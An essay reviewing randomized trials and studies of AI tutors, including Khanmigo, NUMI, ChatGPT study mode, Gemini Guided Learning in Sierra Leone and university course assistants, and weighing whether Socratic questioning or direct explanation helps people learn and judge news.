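Before the trial's results came out, Khan conceded in an interview for Barnum's *Why Sal Khan's AI revolution hasn't happened yet, according to Sal Khan* (2026) that the tutor was "a non-event" for a lot of students. He compared it to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to come over. Khan later objected to the inference that AI tutoring had failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he explains that the remark was about the first version, which had not changed learning as much as many had hoped.

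One explanation for the low use is that students dislike being questioned when they want an answer. According to Barshay, many students tried to get answers out of Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. Some messages fit this account, including one from a student who demanded the answer because they saw no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong. But Oreopoulos and Low do not report whether students gave up after a refusal. Among students still in the remedial sessions, chats stayed at about 2.6 a week from the fall of 2025 to the spring of 2026, although weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes. If students were abandoning the tutor in frustration, we would expect a steeper decline.

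Some evidence from universities suggests that students avoid guidance. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI assistants in science and computing courses, using GPT-5 to classify the messages. Four of the five assistants were optional tools that guided students with questions and hints, and the fifth was unrestricted. They report that students ignored the guidance in 49.0% of their responses to it, reworded their request to get around it in 20.8%, and asked outright for the answer in 18.3%.

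The percentages may describe only part of the guidance that students received, so they don't show that students accepted only about one hint in eight. Kobler and colleagues also calculated a resistance score between 0 and 1, in which asking for the answer counts as 1 and ignoring guidance counts as 0.5. The percentages for those two responses alone would produce a score of 0.43, but the average was about 0.23.

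A comparison of two biochemistry tutors in the same course is more informative. One gave the answer if students pressed for it, while the other only asked questions until students showed that they understood. Resistance to the strict tutor was about twice as high, at 0.33 compared with 0.16. This is consistent with a dislike of questions, but students also used the strict tutor later in the semester, with nearly 60% of its use in a single exam week. Students resisted guidance from the unrestricted assistant about as much as they resisted the four guiding tools on average. Kobler and colleagues did not ask students about their motives, so they cannot separate a dislike of questions from a shortage of time.

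Khan's explanation, besides motivation, is that students often don't know enough to ask a good question. That is plausible for students who are behind in mathematics. It would explain why so few typed a question, but not why they so rarely clicked a ready-made request, which they could do without knowing what was wrong.

Oreopoulos and Low put more weight on habit and effort. Asking for help interrupts the student's routine and takes effort now, while the benefit comes later and seems small for any single mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for keen students, but that "most students don't use it that way". This account fits the finding that students wrote to Khanmigo about as rarely after mistakes as at other times. It is still a guess about motives, which the researchers did not measure.

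Students probably had good reason not to consult Khanmigo after some of their mistakes. A student can correct a subtraction slip alone, and these students had a teacher in the room with only a handful of others to look after. Nobody knows what share of mistakes should have led to a conversation. The 17% that did is low, but the right share is below 100%. Low use is not universal, since use of AI tutoring was high in Sierra Leone.

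### Opening the tutor automatically

The remaining explanation is that Khanmigo was in the wrong place, because students had to click to open it. Khan Academy removed that click during the trial, and from 29 January 2026 the chat opened by itself shortly after the exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo, either in general or after mistakes, or in how many messages they sent once they had started. This before-and-after comparison was not randomized, so something else could have masked a small improvement, but the click was evidently not the main obstacle. Students can ignore an open chat about as easily as a closed one, and this one opened before they had made a mistake.

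Khan Academy has since made a larger change, which reached school districts after the trial ended, so the Tennessee results do not apply to the new version. As Barshay describes it, Khanmigo now appears when a student gets a problem wrong and offers to work through it with them. If a student asks for help before trying, it offers little more than a hint and some encouragement. Schools can also turn Khanmigo off. Khan wrote that all of Khan Academy's partner districts would use the new version in the 2026–27 school year.

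An experiment with a similar arrangement gives some idea of what to expect. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave nearly 7,000 students in the same district one class period on NUMI, a mathematics practice website built for the research. They randomly assigned each student to a version with or without an AI tutor. Separately, they assigned half the students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, while the others could move on more freely. About a week later, the students took a four-question test without help, half of it on a topic they had not practised.

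In the version without AI, students saw a worked solution after a wrong answer. A student's first mistake in the AI version started a walkthrough. The tutor named the likely misunderstanding, then went through the solution step by step, asking a question at each step. After later mistakes, students alternated between reading the solution and doing another walkthrough. The walkthroughs started automatically, but students could skip them.

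The researchers expected the rule to give students a reason to pay attention to the help, because skipping through it would leave them stuck on the next question. The results below are from the first exercise, for students who had to follow the rule.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Next attempt correct after a mistake | 32% | 40% |
| Attempts needed to reach the next correct answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
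| Minutes needed to reach the next correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Correct a week later, practised topic | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| Correct a week later, topic not practised | 33.9% | 34.1% |

Students with the tutor recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts but took almost three minutes longer. Some of the improvement came from a hint button that they could press before answering. But among students who got the second question wrong, those with the tutor were about six percentage points more likely to get the third one right, even under pessimistic assumptions about the button's effect.

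A week later, the students who had used the tutor were about three percentage points more likely to correctly answer the question on practised material. The difference narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = .065), and this was one of several outcomes the researchers examined. On the question that matched the second, harder exercise, the gap was only about one point, though many students had run out of time before reaching that exercise. The evidence of lasting learning is weak, but the gain would be worthwhile if real, since an ordinary practice session with neither AI nor the three-in-a-row rule raised scores on the same kind of question by only about four points.

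Unlike the fencing experiment, this one gave the tutored students no extra time. Everyone had the same class period, so time spent with the tutor left less for practice. Students under the rule completed about seven questions in the first exercise when they had AI and about ten when they didn't. They did no worse on the test despite practising less.

Opening the tutor after mistakes does not seem to be enough on its own, since it brought no detectable benefit a week later among students who could move on freely. The rule alone did not improve test scores either, although it raised the share of students who got three in a row by 29 percentage points. Only the combination looked promising, and Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students need both a reason to keep working on a mistake and useful help while they do so.

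Greater use does not guarantee more learning either. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in American elementary schools in which human tutors got pupils to use an AI reading platform more but did not raise their achievement.

Khan told Barshay that Khan Academy planned to give students credit for using Khanmigo after a mistake, so that a problem redone with its help could count as one of five correct answers. That would probably increase use. But NUMI's rule gave students a reason to understand the help, because they also had to get the next questions right. Under Khan Academy's plan, a student could earn credit by following Khanmigo's hints on a single problem. As in the Turkish school, success with hints might then not carry over to an exam.

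## Study modes and course tutors built into teaching

In 2025 OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. In each mode, the general chatbot acts as a tutor that asks questions. Schools and universities also began to build AI tutors into lessons and courses, where a teacher can decide when students use them and for what.

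Randomized trials of these tools have found effects ranging from a gain of about a third of a standard deviation to a slightly larger loss. The tutor in the trial with the large loss mostly gave direct answers, and few students used it, so that result is poor evidence against joint inquiry. The gains are not very good evidence for joint inquiry either, because the students who gained usually received much more than just a tutor that asks questions.

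### Instructions laid over a general model

The three modes run on the same models that otherwise give finished answers. The company behind each mode adds system instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message and which describe how it should behave. The two prompts in the Turkish school served the same purpose. OpenAI wrote its instructions with teachers, scientists and experts on teaching, according to *Introducing study mode* (2025). OpenAI instructs the model to draw the student into the work, limit how much there is to take in at once, prompt reflection, encourage curiosity and give usable feedback. A student who brings a problem may first have to say what they already know, where they got stuck or what they would try next, before getting hints, small steps and quiz questions.

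*TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) reports that Claude's learning mode and Guided Learning also rely on written instructions. But Google has also trained its models for teaching. Its LearnLM team first gave a separate model extra training in how to tutor, and Google later built those abilities into Gemini. The team then focused on getting models to follow any teaching instructions a teacher or developer writes, because it found ideal tutoring too hard to define.

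OpenAI began with instructions because it could revise them quickly. It accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" in exchange, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. More than a year later, study mode is still a separate setting, and OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* warns that it may sometimes give a direct answer. On a computer, a student can press backspace to switch it off mid-conversation. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* points out that students still have to choose not to cheat.

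The most important change since the launch is that others can now turn study mode on for a student. Some universities and schools that use ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, can require it in ordinary conversations. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set "Study hours", during which new conversations start in study mode. Neither setting covers Projects or GPTs (customised versions of the chatbot). Study hours also don't affect existing conversations, so a teenager can presumably avoid study mode's questions by returning to an older chat.

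Study hours are a feature of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI began to roll out on 18 August 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI tries to enrol young users automatically. The company announced flashcards and quizzes for them in October, in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. In May 2026 the academic Ethan Mollick noticed that study mode seemed to have disappeared, and OpenAI replied that it still worked for anyone who typed "/study" or "/learn", according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026). Study mode now has a menu entry.

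### Hints that do the student's work

Perczel and colleagues tested all three modes by hand in dozens of conversations and called their teaching abilities "rudimentary". The modes often missed what the student was trying to learn, asked multiple-choice questions more than open ones, wrote too much and gave away answers. When a student was confused, the modes tended to reword the problem instead of finding out why. The three companies' products behaved similarly. The researchers think this is because general training rewards complete answers in as few turns as possible, and that instructions can only partly override this training.

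They had reached that view while building a tutor on GPT-4. Every new situation required more instructions, and even varying the number and placement of its questions never worked reliably. One of the instructors at the 19 universities described below had similar trouble and changed the prompt several times, but the tool "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

This criticism of the three modes is informal, and it concerns the models of 2025. Perczel and Chow also work for the tutoring company Polygence and were presenting a rival model they had trained on recordings of its tutors. Students talked roughly twice as much with that model, but the students were simulated. The criticism is worth taking seriously mainly because an independent tester ran into some of the same problems.

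That tester, a college writing teacher, reported in Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) that study mode did well on specific mathematical questions. When the teacher deliberately wrote 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, study mode identified the mistake and guided the teacher step by step in correcting it.

Study mode did much worse with an essay on whether social media is good or bad for society. It declined to write the essay, but once the teacher had chosen the negative side, it listed common objections to pick from without asking why the teacher held that view. It then offered a thesis sentence with three blanks. When the teacher submitted an opening paragraph, study mode criticised it fairly but also supplied a rewritten version as an "example", which a student could copy.

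Withholding the answer is a much clearer rule in mathematics than in writing. A student who is told the next step in an equation may still have most of the problem to solve. An essay has no single answer to withhold, and most of the work is choosing the objections and wording the thesis. A tutor that supplies these can leave the student very little to think about, even if it follows a rule against writing the essay.

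### OpenAI's trial of study mode

OpenAI ran its own randomized trial with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, and published early results in March 2026 in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*. One group studied with Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used slightly different versions of study mode and switched versions between subjects. The sessions before each exam nominally lasted 40 minutes. OpenAI counted everyone it had offered study mode, however much they used it.

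In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than those without AI. If the group without AI had averaged 60 points, for example, the study mode group would have averaged 69. In neuroscience, students with study mode also scored higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

OpenAI found a gain in one of two subjects, in an unfinished analysis of its own product. Even if the result holds, it shows only that study mode can be better for revision than a search engine, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes found that undergraduates with unrestricted AI learned more than those with no AI, so the students in OpenAI's study might have done just as well with a chatbot that explained everything on request.

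OpenAI concluded that an exam after a short session is a poor measure of how people learn over time. With the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, it is now testing a broader set of measures, including persistence and motivation, on nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months.

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI tested Guided Learning in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone in autumn 2025. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the results for 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total. The rest continued with ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, so training alone cannot explain a difference between the groups.

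In the Guided Learning lessons, the teachers introduced the aims, had students work in pairs with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up. They also wrote opening prompts and questions for the students to use. The students therefore did not have to decide whether to open the tutor or how to begin. Having to make those decisions may have kept many American students from using Khanmigo.

Gemini mostly followed its instructions. It asked scaffolding questions in about 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2.1%. For the first six weeks the classes used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that Perczel and colleagues had tried, so its tendency to give away answers seems to have rarely appeared in lessons that a teacher had planned. The students seldom pushed for answers either, and getting them was the focus of just 5% of conversations.

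On a test that an outside organisation designed and ran, the Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 standard deviations (SD) more than the others. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

The LearnLM team also describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, which is hard to believe of an eight-week programme. The conversion depends on how much students in low- and middle-income countries usually progress on such tests, and it implies that they gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year. The SD figure is a better guide to what the students learned.

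According to attendance records, 69% of the students completed at least the requested 12 hours, and the average was about 15 hours. The LearnLM team estimates an effect of 0.380 SD for students who completed the 12 hours. But this is close to the overall effect divided by 69%, a calculation that assumes students who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing. The team also estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour of use, which implies only about 0.19 SD from 12 hours.

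Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. Each additional SD on the first test was associated with an extra gain of 0.195 SD. If that pattern held across the range, a student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD.

The LearnLM team suspects that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held the weaker students back. A tutor that mostly asks questions probably makes these problems worse, since the student has to read each question and know enough to try to answer it. The result would still fit Asher and colleagues' mastery account if the weakest students could not answer even the smaller questions.

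### British tutors who cut the questions short

Google's team had already tried its LearnLM model in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a joint report with the mathematics platform Eedi, covers 165 students aged 13 to 15. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave them either a written hint about that mistake or a chat with a tutor. It randomly assigned chats to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, with a human tutor approving, editing or replacing each message LearnLM drafted. LearnLM's instructions were to guide students to find their own mistake.

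| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right on the second try | Some later question on the topic right | First question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the most informative because students answered that question without help. Those who had chatted with the supervised AI scored ten percentage points higher than those who had read a hint. They scored 5.5 points higher than students with a human tutor, with an uncertainty range of −1.4 to 12.4, so the AI probably helped more than a human tutor did, though the range includes zero. The next topic came soon after the previous one and built on it, so the trial did not test whether students remembered anything weeks later.

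The 17 supervising tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts and nothing harmful. They most often edited messages to change the pace, which accounted for 44% of their edits. All five tutors the researchers interviewed said LearnLM would ask students to explain how they got a right answer when the students wanted to move on. One tutor said that students "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question.

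The trial therefore tested Socratic questioning after people had removed many of its most annoying questions. LearnLM alone might have taught just as well, but it would probably have frustrated students more. In the fencing experiment, a simple program ended the questions as soon as the participant wrote a correct equation, which may be a cheaper way to prevent the same problem.

### Gains at 19 universities and a loss at Maryland

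Two recent university trials seem to contradict each other. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found that exam scores rose by 0.32 SD in classes with AI tools. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that final grades at the University of Maryland were 0.37 SD lower in classes with an AI tutor than in other sections of the same course.

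Li and colleagues helped instructors in statistics, data analysis and other applied subjects build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their own students. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce their tools immediately or a term later. They then compared each class's exam results with those from earlier years and checked whether the classes with AI had improved more than the others. Students took the exams without AI, usually on paper and under supervision.

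The 0.32 SD gain has a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59, and a class-level analysis gave a gain of 0.26. The study found no reliable change in course evaluations or in engagement measures such as attendance and completed homework.

Only some of these tools were for joint inquiry. Instructors in 19 classes built coaches that used Socratic questioning. Others built practice tutors, simulations, characters for students to interview, or guides to the course's materials and deadlines. The average class used tools that served three of the seven purposes the researchers distinguished. Li and colleagues report that most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. But when students described what they valued, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation and only 2% mentioned support for critical thinking, so plentiful practice questions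 could account for much of the gain.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was too small to tell which tools worked. They more confidently attribute its success to instructors designing the tools themselves, and they contrast this with the harm other researchers found from generic or centrally designed tools. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they could not test it without giving some classes a tool designed by someone else, and all the tools in their trial came from instructors.

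The Maryland trial, in the autumn of 2025, did use one central tool, the university's "virtual study assistant". The trial involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, and half of the instructors got the assistant for their classes. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had selected. Instructors could choose between a direct-instruction mode, which gave answers immediately, and a tutoring mode, which guided students towards them. Direct instruction was the default, and only two instructors had the tutoring mode on at the end of the term.

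Most students used the assistant mainly to get answers. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice and test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. The October 2026 working paper was titled *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, but the latest version's title more accurately refers to access to a tutor.

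In sections of the same course, participation in discussions, assignments and quizzes on the course website was much lower with the assistant than without it, by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, including those that the researchers could compare only with similar courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to college as among other students.

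### Bartanen's objection to the Maryland result

Bartanen, an education professor, considers these effects implausibly large. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), Bartanen points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those users had just one session. Most courses had almost no use.

Arithmetic supports the objection. Only 15% of the students used the assistant. If it harmed only them, they must have lost an average of about 2.5 SD each to lower the whole group's average by 0.37 SD. A loss that large would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, in many cases after a single session. Even the smaller estimate for all courses would require an average loss of nearly 2 SD per user.

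The assistant could in principle have affected students who never opened it. Liu and colleagues argue that the wider AI environment matters, and students had other AI tools. An official assistant might, for example, have made them feel freer to use ChatGPT for their assignments. But it is hard to accept that this caused such a large effect without evidence that students in those classes used other tools more.

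Chance differences between instructors could also explain the results, because the researchers randomly assigned only 30 instructors rather than individual students. Instructors differ in how strictly they grade, and participation depends on how many quizzes and discussions they set. A few strict graders or light users of the website could shift the averages considerably. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing instructors of the same course, but this left fewer instructors to compare.

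The university has not treated the result as proof of harm. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, who commissioned and co-authored the study, said that "we don't have clear findings" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). Rice wants to know what instructors and students need before the university makes the assistant generally available. The low use is the trial's most secure finding, and it matches what happened with Khanmigo.

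### What teachers do for take-up

The LearnLM team expected low use in Sierra Leone too, since voluntary take-up of new tools is often around 5%. The 69% figure from Sierra Leone is not directly comparable, because the tutor was part of the lesson, so students reached 12 hours largely by attending. At Maryland, instructors received how-to guides, suggested talking points and weekly statistics on use, but students could ignore the assistant without missing anything in class.

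Another project by Liu suggests that even a modest role for teachers helps. In *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026), Barshay describes Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 middle-school students. Teachers chose and assigned the problems. The half of students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the end-of-year test than similar students who solved fewer. But the comparison was not randomized. Two problems a week is also a low threshold, and only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

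Scheduling time for an AI tutor does not always get pupils to use it. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, describes two trials of an AI reading platform. Nearly half of the elementary-school pupils who worked alone never used the platform, even though they had sessions set aside for it. Adding an adult whose job was to keep pupils engaged, not to teach them, improved engagement.

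*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* summarises a research brief reporting that human oversight of AI tutors has so far increased engagement but not achievement. But the Sierra Leone teachers did far more than supervise, and the LearnLM team considers their work to have been as essential to the gains as Gemini.

### Asking or telling

Because teachers contributed so much, the Sierra Leone trial cannot show that Gemini's questions were what helped. The other trials have similar problems, since the groups in each differed in several ways besides whether an assistant asked questions or gave answers.

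| Trial | What the comparison group had | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study mode | Search engine and videos | Any access to AI |
| Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons | AI, devices, work in pairs, newly planned lessons |
| Eedi | A written hint | A live conversation and a human supervisor |
| 19 universities | The same kinds of course without the new tools | Practice questions, simulations, course guides |
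| Maryland | The same or similar courses without the assistant | Access to an assistant that mostly gave answers |

A school deciding whether to adopt one of these packages can still use the results, since it would get the whole package. But someone designing an assistant needs to know whether it should ask questions or explain, and a trial can show that only if both groups have the same model, lesson and amount of time. Study mode would make such a trial fairly easy, because researchers could require it for half the students and disable it for the rest. The fencing experiment came closer to this by comparing a Socratic tutor with written explanations, although people also spent longer with the tutor.

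*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a university experiment in which 334 students prepared for an exam, with rewards for good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some had to read by themselves before they could use the same tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students who had it from the start outscored those who had to wait by 0.21 SD.

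This experiment varied when help was available but did not vary whether the tutor asked questions. It is still evidence against the idea that making students work alone first is always better. But like Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates, these students were trying to understand a text rather than practising a procedure.

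## Questions in place of explanations when judging arguments and news

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had an AI give people the same information about short arguments either as a question or as an explanation. People were better at spotting flawed arguments when the AI asked. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week study in which a chatbot discussed false news with people and argued for the right answer. The chatbot corrected people's mistakes very effectively, but they became no better at judging news by themselves.

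### The same flaw as an explanation and as a question

In a study by Danry and colleagues, 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the reason given. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives one of the statements: violent video games cause aggression, because one player stabbed another after losing at the shooting game Counter-Strike. The stabbing may well have happened, but a single case cannot show how violent games affect players in general.

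An AI that explains would call the argument invalid and describe this flaw. In the researchers' alternative, AI-framed questioning, the AI presents the same information as a question. Here it might ask whether one player's attack is enough to show that such games make people aggressive. The question points to the weak step about as clearly as the explanation, but leaves the reader to decide whether the step holds.

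People recognised logically flawed statements significantly better with the questions than with explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that the questions made people want more information before deciding. The explanations seem to have had the opposite effect on some people. In Rani and colleagues' summary of the earlier experiment, participants given explanations instead of questions reported going along with the AI because it sounded knowledgeable.

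The advantage of questions over explanations is surprising because the explaining system was always correct. Anyone who accepted all its explanations would have made no mistakes, so some people must have skipped, misread or rejected them. A question may be harder to skip, since it makes little sense until the reader has thought about the argument.

Good judgment requires accepting sound arguments as well as spotting flawed ones. A question beside a statement might just make people more suspicious, which would help them catch bad arguments but could also lead them to reject more good ones. The reported gain was specific to flawed statements, so it does not rule this out.

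It is also unclear how far the result applies to today's assistants. Researchers can guarantee that an AI is correct only if they know the right answer to every statement in advance. An assistant in ordinary use has to find the weak step and write a question about it by itself. Current models would rarely miss a flaw as plain as the one in the Counter-Strike argument, but in a subtler argument they might question the wrong step and send the reader looking for a flaw that isn't there.

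On the other hand, people probably find it easier to disagree with a mistaken AI when it asks a question than when it gives a confident explanation. The experiment could not test this because the AI was never mistaken. Other researchers have since asked people similar questions as they decided whether to follow an AI's recommendation.

### Four weeks of conversations about news

Danry and colleagues measured how well people performed with AI assistance. In a four-week study, Rani and colleagues measured performance both with and without it. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 completed all three sessions, held two weeks apart, and passed the attention checks. Participants judged news photographs with headlines, some real and some made by AI.

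In each session, participants first judged four items, two real and two fake, and said how confident they were. They then discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items without help.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to Google Search, and was instructed to persuade people to bring their beliefs in line with the truth. In one conversation, a participant thought that a photograph of people voting in Kyrgyzstan was fake because the soldiers made the scene look staged. The chatbot replied that the *New York Times* and other outlets had reported the vote. It explained that soldiers often guard elections in unstable countries, and that the building looked like a gymnasium, a common place to vote. The participant went from 60% confident that the item was fake to 100% confident that it was real.

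People who started with a wrong answer changed it 81% of the time, while those who started with a right answer kept it 99% of the time. On average, the conversations raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

Participants did not get better at judging items without the chatbot's help. At the start of the third session, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the new items they judged right after talking to the chatbot, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the third session than in the first, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Almost all of this decline came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points from each session to the next.

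The 15-point drop in people's ability to identify fake news without AI comes from comparing only the tests they took immediately after using the chatbot. They did better when they came back two weeks later, so Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness caused at least part of the decline. Press reports made it sound like a lasting loss of skill. Conner-Simons, for example, writes in *Your brain on AI* that by week four people had become 15% worse at identifying fake news without AI than they were before.

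Even that explanation goes a little beyond the data. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives that difference a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The real decline may therefore be modest and about the same in both tests.

We also don't know that the chatbot caused the decline, because every participant used it. People who judged news for four weeks without AI might also have grown bored and careless, or the fakes in the last session might have been harder to spot. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a group without AI. The finding that people did not noticeably improve is more secure. By the start of the last session, they had had eight conversations with a chatbot that could judge these items, and the margin of error allows for a gain of less than two points.

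### Guiding questions and unaided judgment

The chatbot was instructed to persuade, but it often asked questions too. Rani and colleagues used a language model to label the chatbot's moves in each conversation, then checked which moves went with better or worse judgments of fake items. The table gives some of the correlations. A correlation of 1 means that a move and accuracy always rose together, −1 means that one always fell as the other rose, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

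| What the chatbot did | Accuracy before the conversation | Accuracy with the chatbot | Accuracy on new items afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | 0.46 | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Probed the user's replies further | – | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Suggested checking other outlets | −0.35 | – | – |
| Compared the claim with known facts | −0.40 | – | −0.23 |
| Gave the answer at the start | −0.31 | – | – |
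| Asked how confident the user was | – | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Argued the opposite side | – | −0.56 | −0.24 |

People given guiding questions made slightly worse judgments during the conversation and better ones afterwards. We would expect this if the questions slowed people down but taught them something, which is how Rani and colleagues interpret it. However, there are several reasons to doubt that the questions made anyone more skilful.

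The chatbot adapted to each user. It had their first rating and was meant to change their mind if they were wrong, so it had more reason to bring up facts or state the answer with people who had misjudged the item, and more freedom to ask questions of people who had judged it correctly. This could produce the correlations in the first column even if nothing the chatbot did had any effect. The last column has the same problem, because people who are good at spotting fakes before a conversation will usually be good at it afterwards too.

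The link between the chatbot's questions and unaided accuracy could also be due to time. By the researchers' count of typical phrases, the chatbot asked fewer questions in the later sessions, when unaided accuracy was also lower. Anything else that changed over the four weeks, such as boredom, could have lowered accuracy and made the questions look helpful.

The study produced thousands of exchanges, but the published percentages imply that each correlation rests on only 48 cases. With a sample that small, the true correlation between guiding questions and later accuracy could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.53. The researchers also tested up to 21 moves against three measures of accuracy, so a few correlations of this size would probably turn up by chance. The result for arguing the opposite side is based on only six cases where the chatbot did this.

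Even if these correlations were causal, they would not support asking questions in general. Asking people how confident they were was associated with worse unaided judgment, and this association was stronger than the one between guiding questions and better judgment. Suggesting that people check other outlets, a typical move in joint inquiry, was also associated with lower accuracy.

MIT Media Lab's own later account, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, concludes that the problem is "not simply 'using AI,' but how AI is used". It recommends systems that guide people through questions and step-by-step evaluation, and accepts that these may be less efficient and less accurate in the moment. It also describes guiding conversations as "associated with improvements in skill", but the correlations are with participants' accuracy, not their improvement, and on average participants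 did not improve.

The recommendation may still be right. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that persuades, and later compare how well the two groups judge new items. Rani and colleagues call for this kind of comparison.

### Correcting a belief and improving judgment

Asking people about the same claim again can show whether a conversation corrected a belief. Testing whether it improved their judgment requires having them judge new claims without help, because a correction can last for months without making a person better at judging other claims.

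The conversation about Kyrgyzstan shows how this can happen. The participant learned that one photograph was real, along with a few facts about elections there. The only fact likely to help with another photograph was that the presence of soldiers at a polling station does not mean the scene is staged. A search for other reports of the vote did the most to settle whether the photograph was real, and the chatbot did that search by itself. By the last session, another participant had noticed the same thing. The chatbot had stressed the need to check several sources, but "they did this for me, so I was fairly passive".

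To teach the skill, an assistant would have to let the user do the search. A search companion for health questions takes a similar approach by teaching people to check sources.

However, the four-week study could easily have missed such learning. The chatbot's instructions stated that users could not look anything up. If participants did not search during the unaided tests either, anyone who had learned to check other outlets could not use that knowledge and had to judge from the photograph and headline alone. This was hard even for the chatbot. In Rani and colleagues' trial on a small sample of items, it got all of them right with search but only 43% without. Newer models would probably do better, but people had little chance of learning from this one how to judge items without search.

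This makes it harder to say whether participants were wrong about their own progress. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as "progressive learners", who started out sceptical of the chatbot and came to believe it had taught them something. In *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, Mansoor quotes Rani as saying that people using AI feel they are getting better at certain tasks when research shows they are not. That may be true here too, since participants in the Turkish and fencing experiments also overrated help that felt useful. But one progressive learner said the chatbot had taught them to compare many credible sources, and they may well have learned that.

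The groups are also rather loosely defined. Rani and colleagues use nearly the same quote from one participant as an example of both people who grew more critical of the AI and people who came to depend on it.

### The case for direct correction

When a false claim is spreading, there may be no time to teach people how to judge it. In May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon was shared thousands of times, and stock-market futures briefly dropped before officials denied that there had been an explosion. Someone about to share that picture, or sell stocks because of it, needs to know that it is fake. Asking them about the shadows in the image would be a poor substitute for telling them, even if it made them better at examining the next one.

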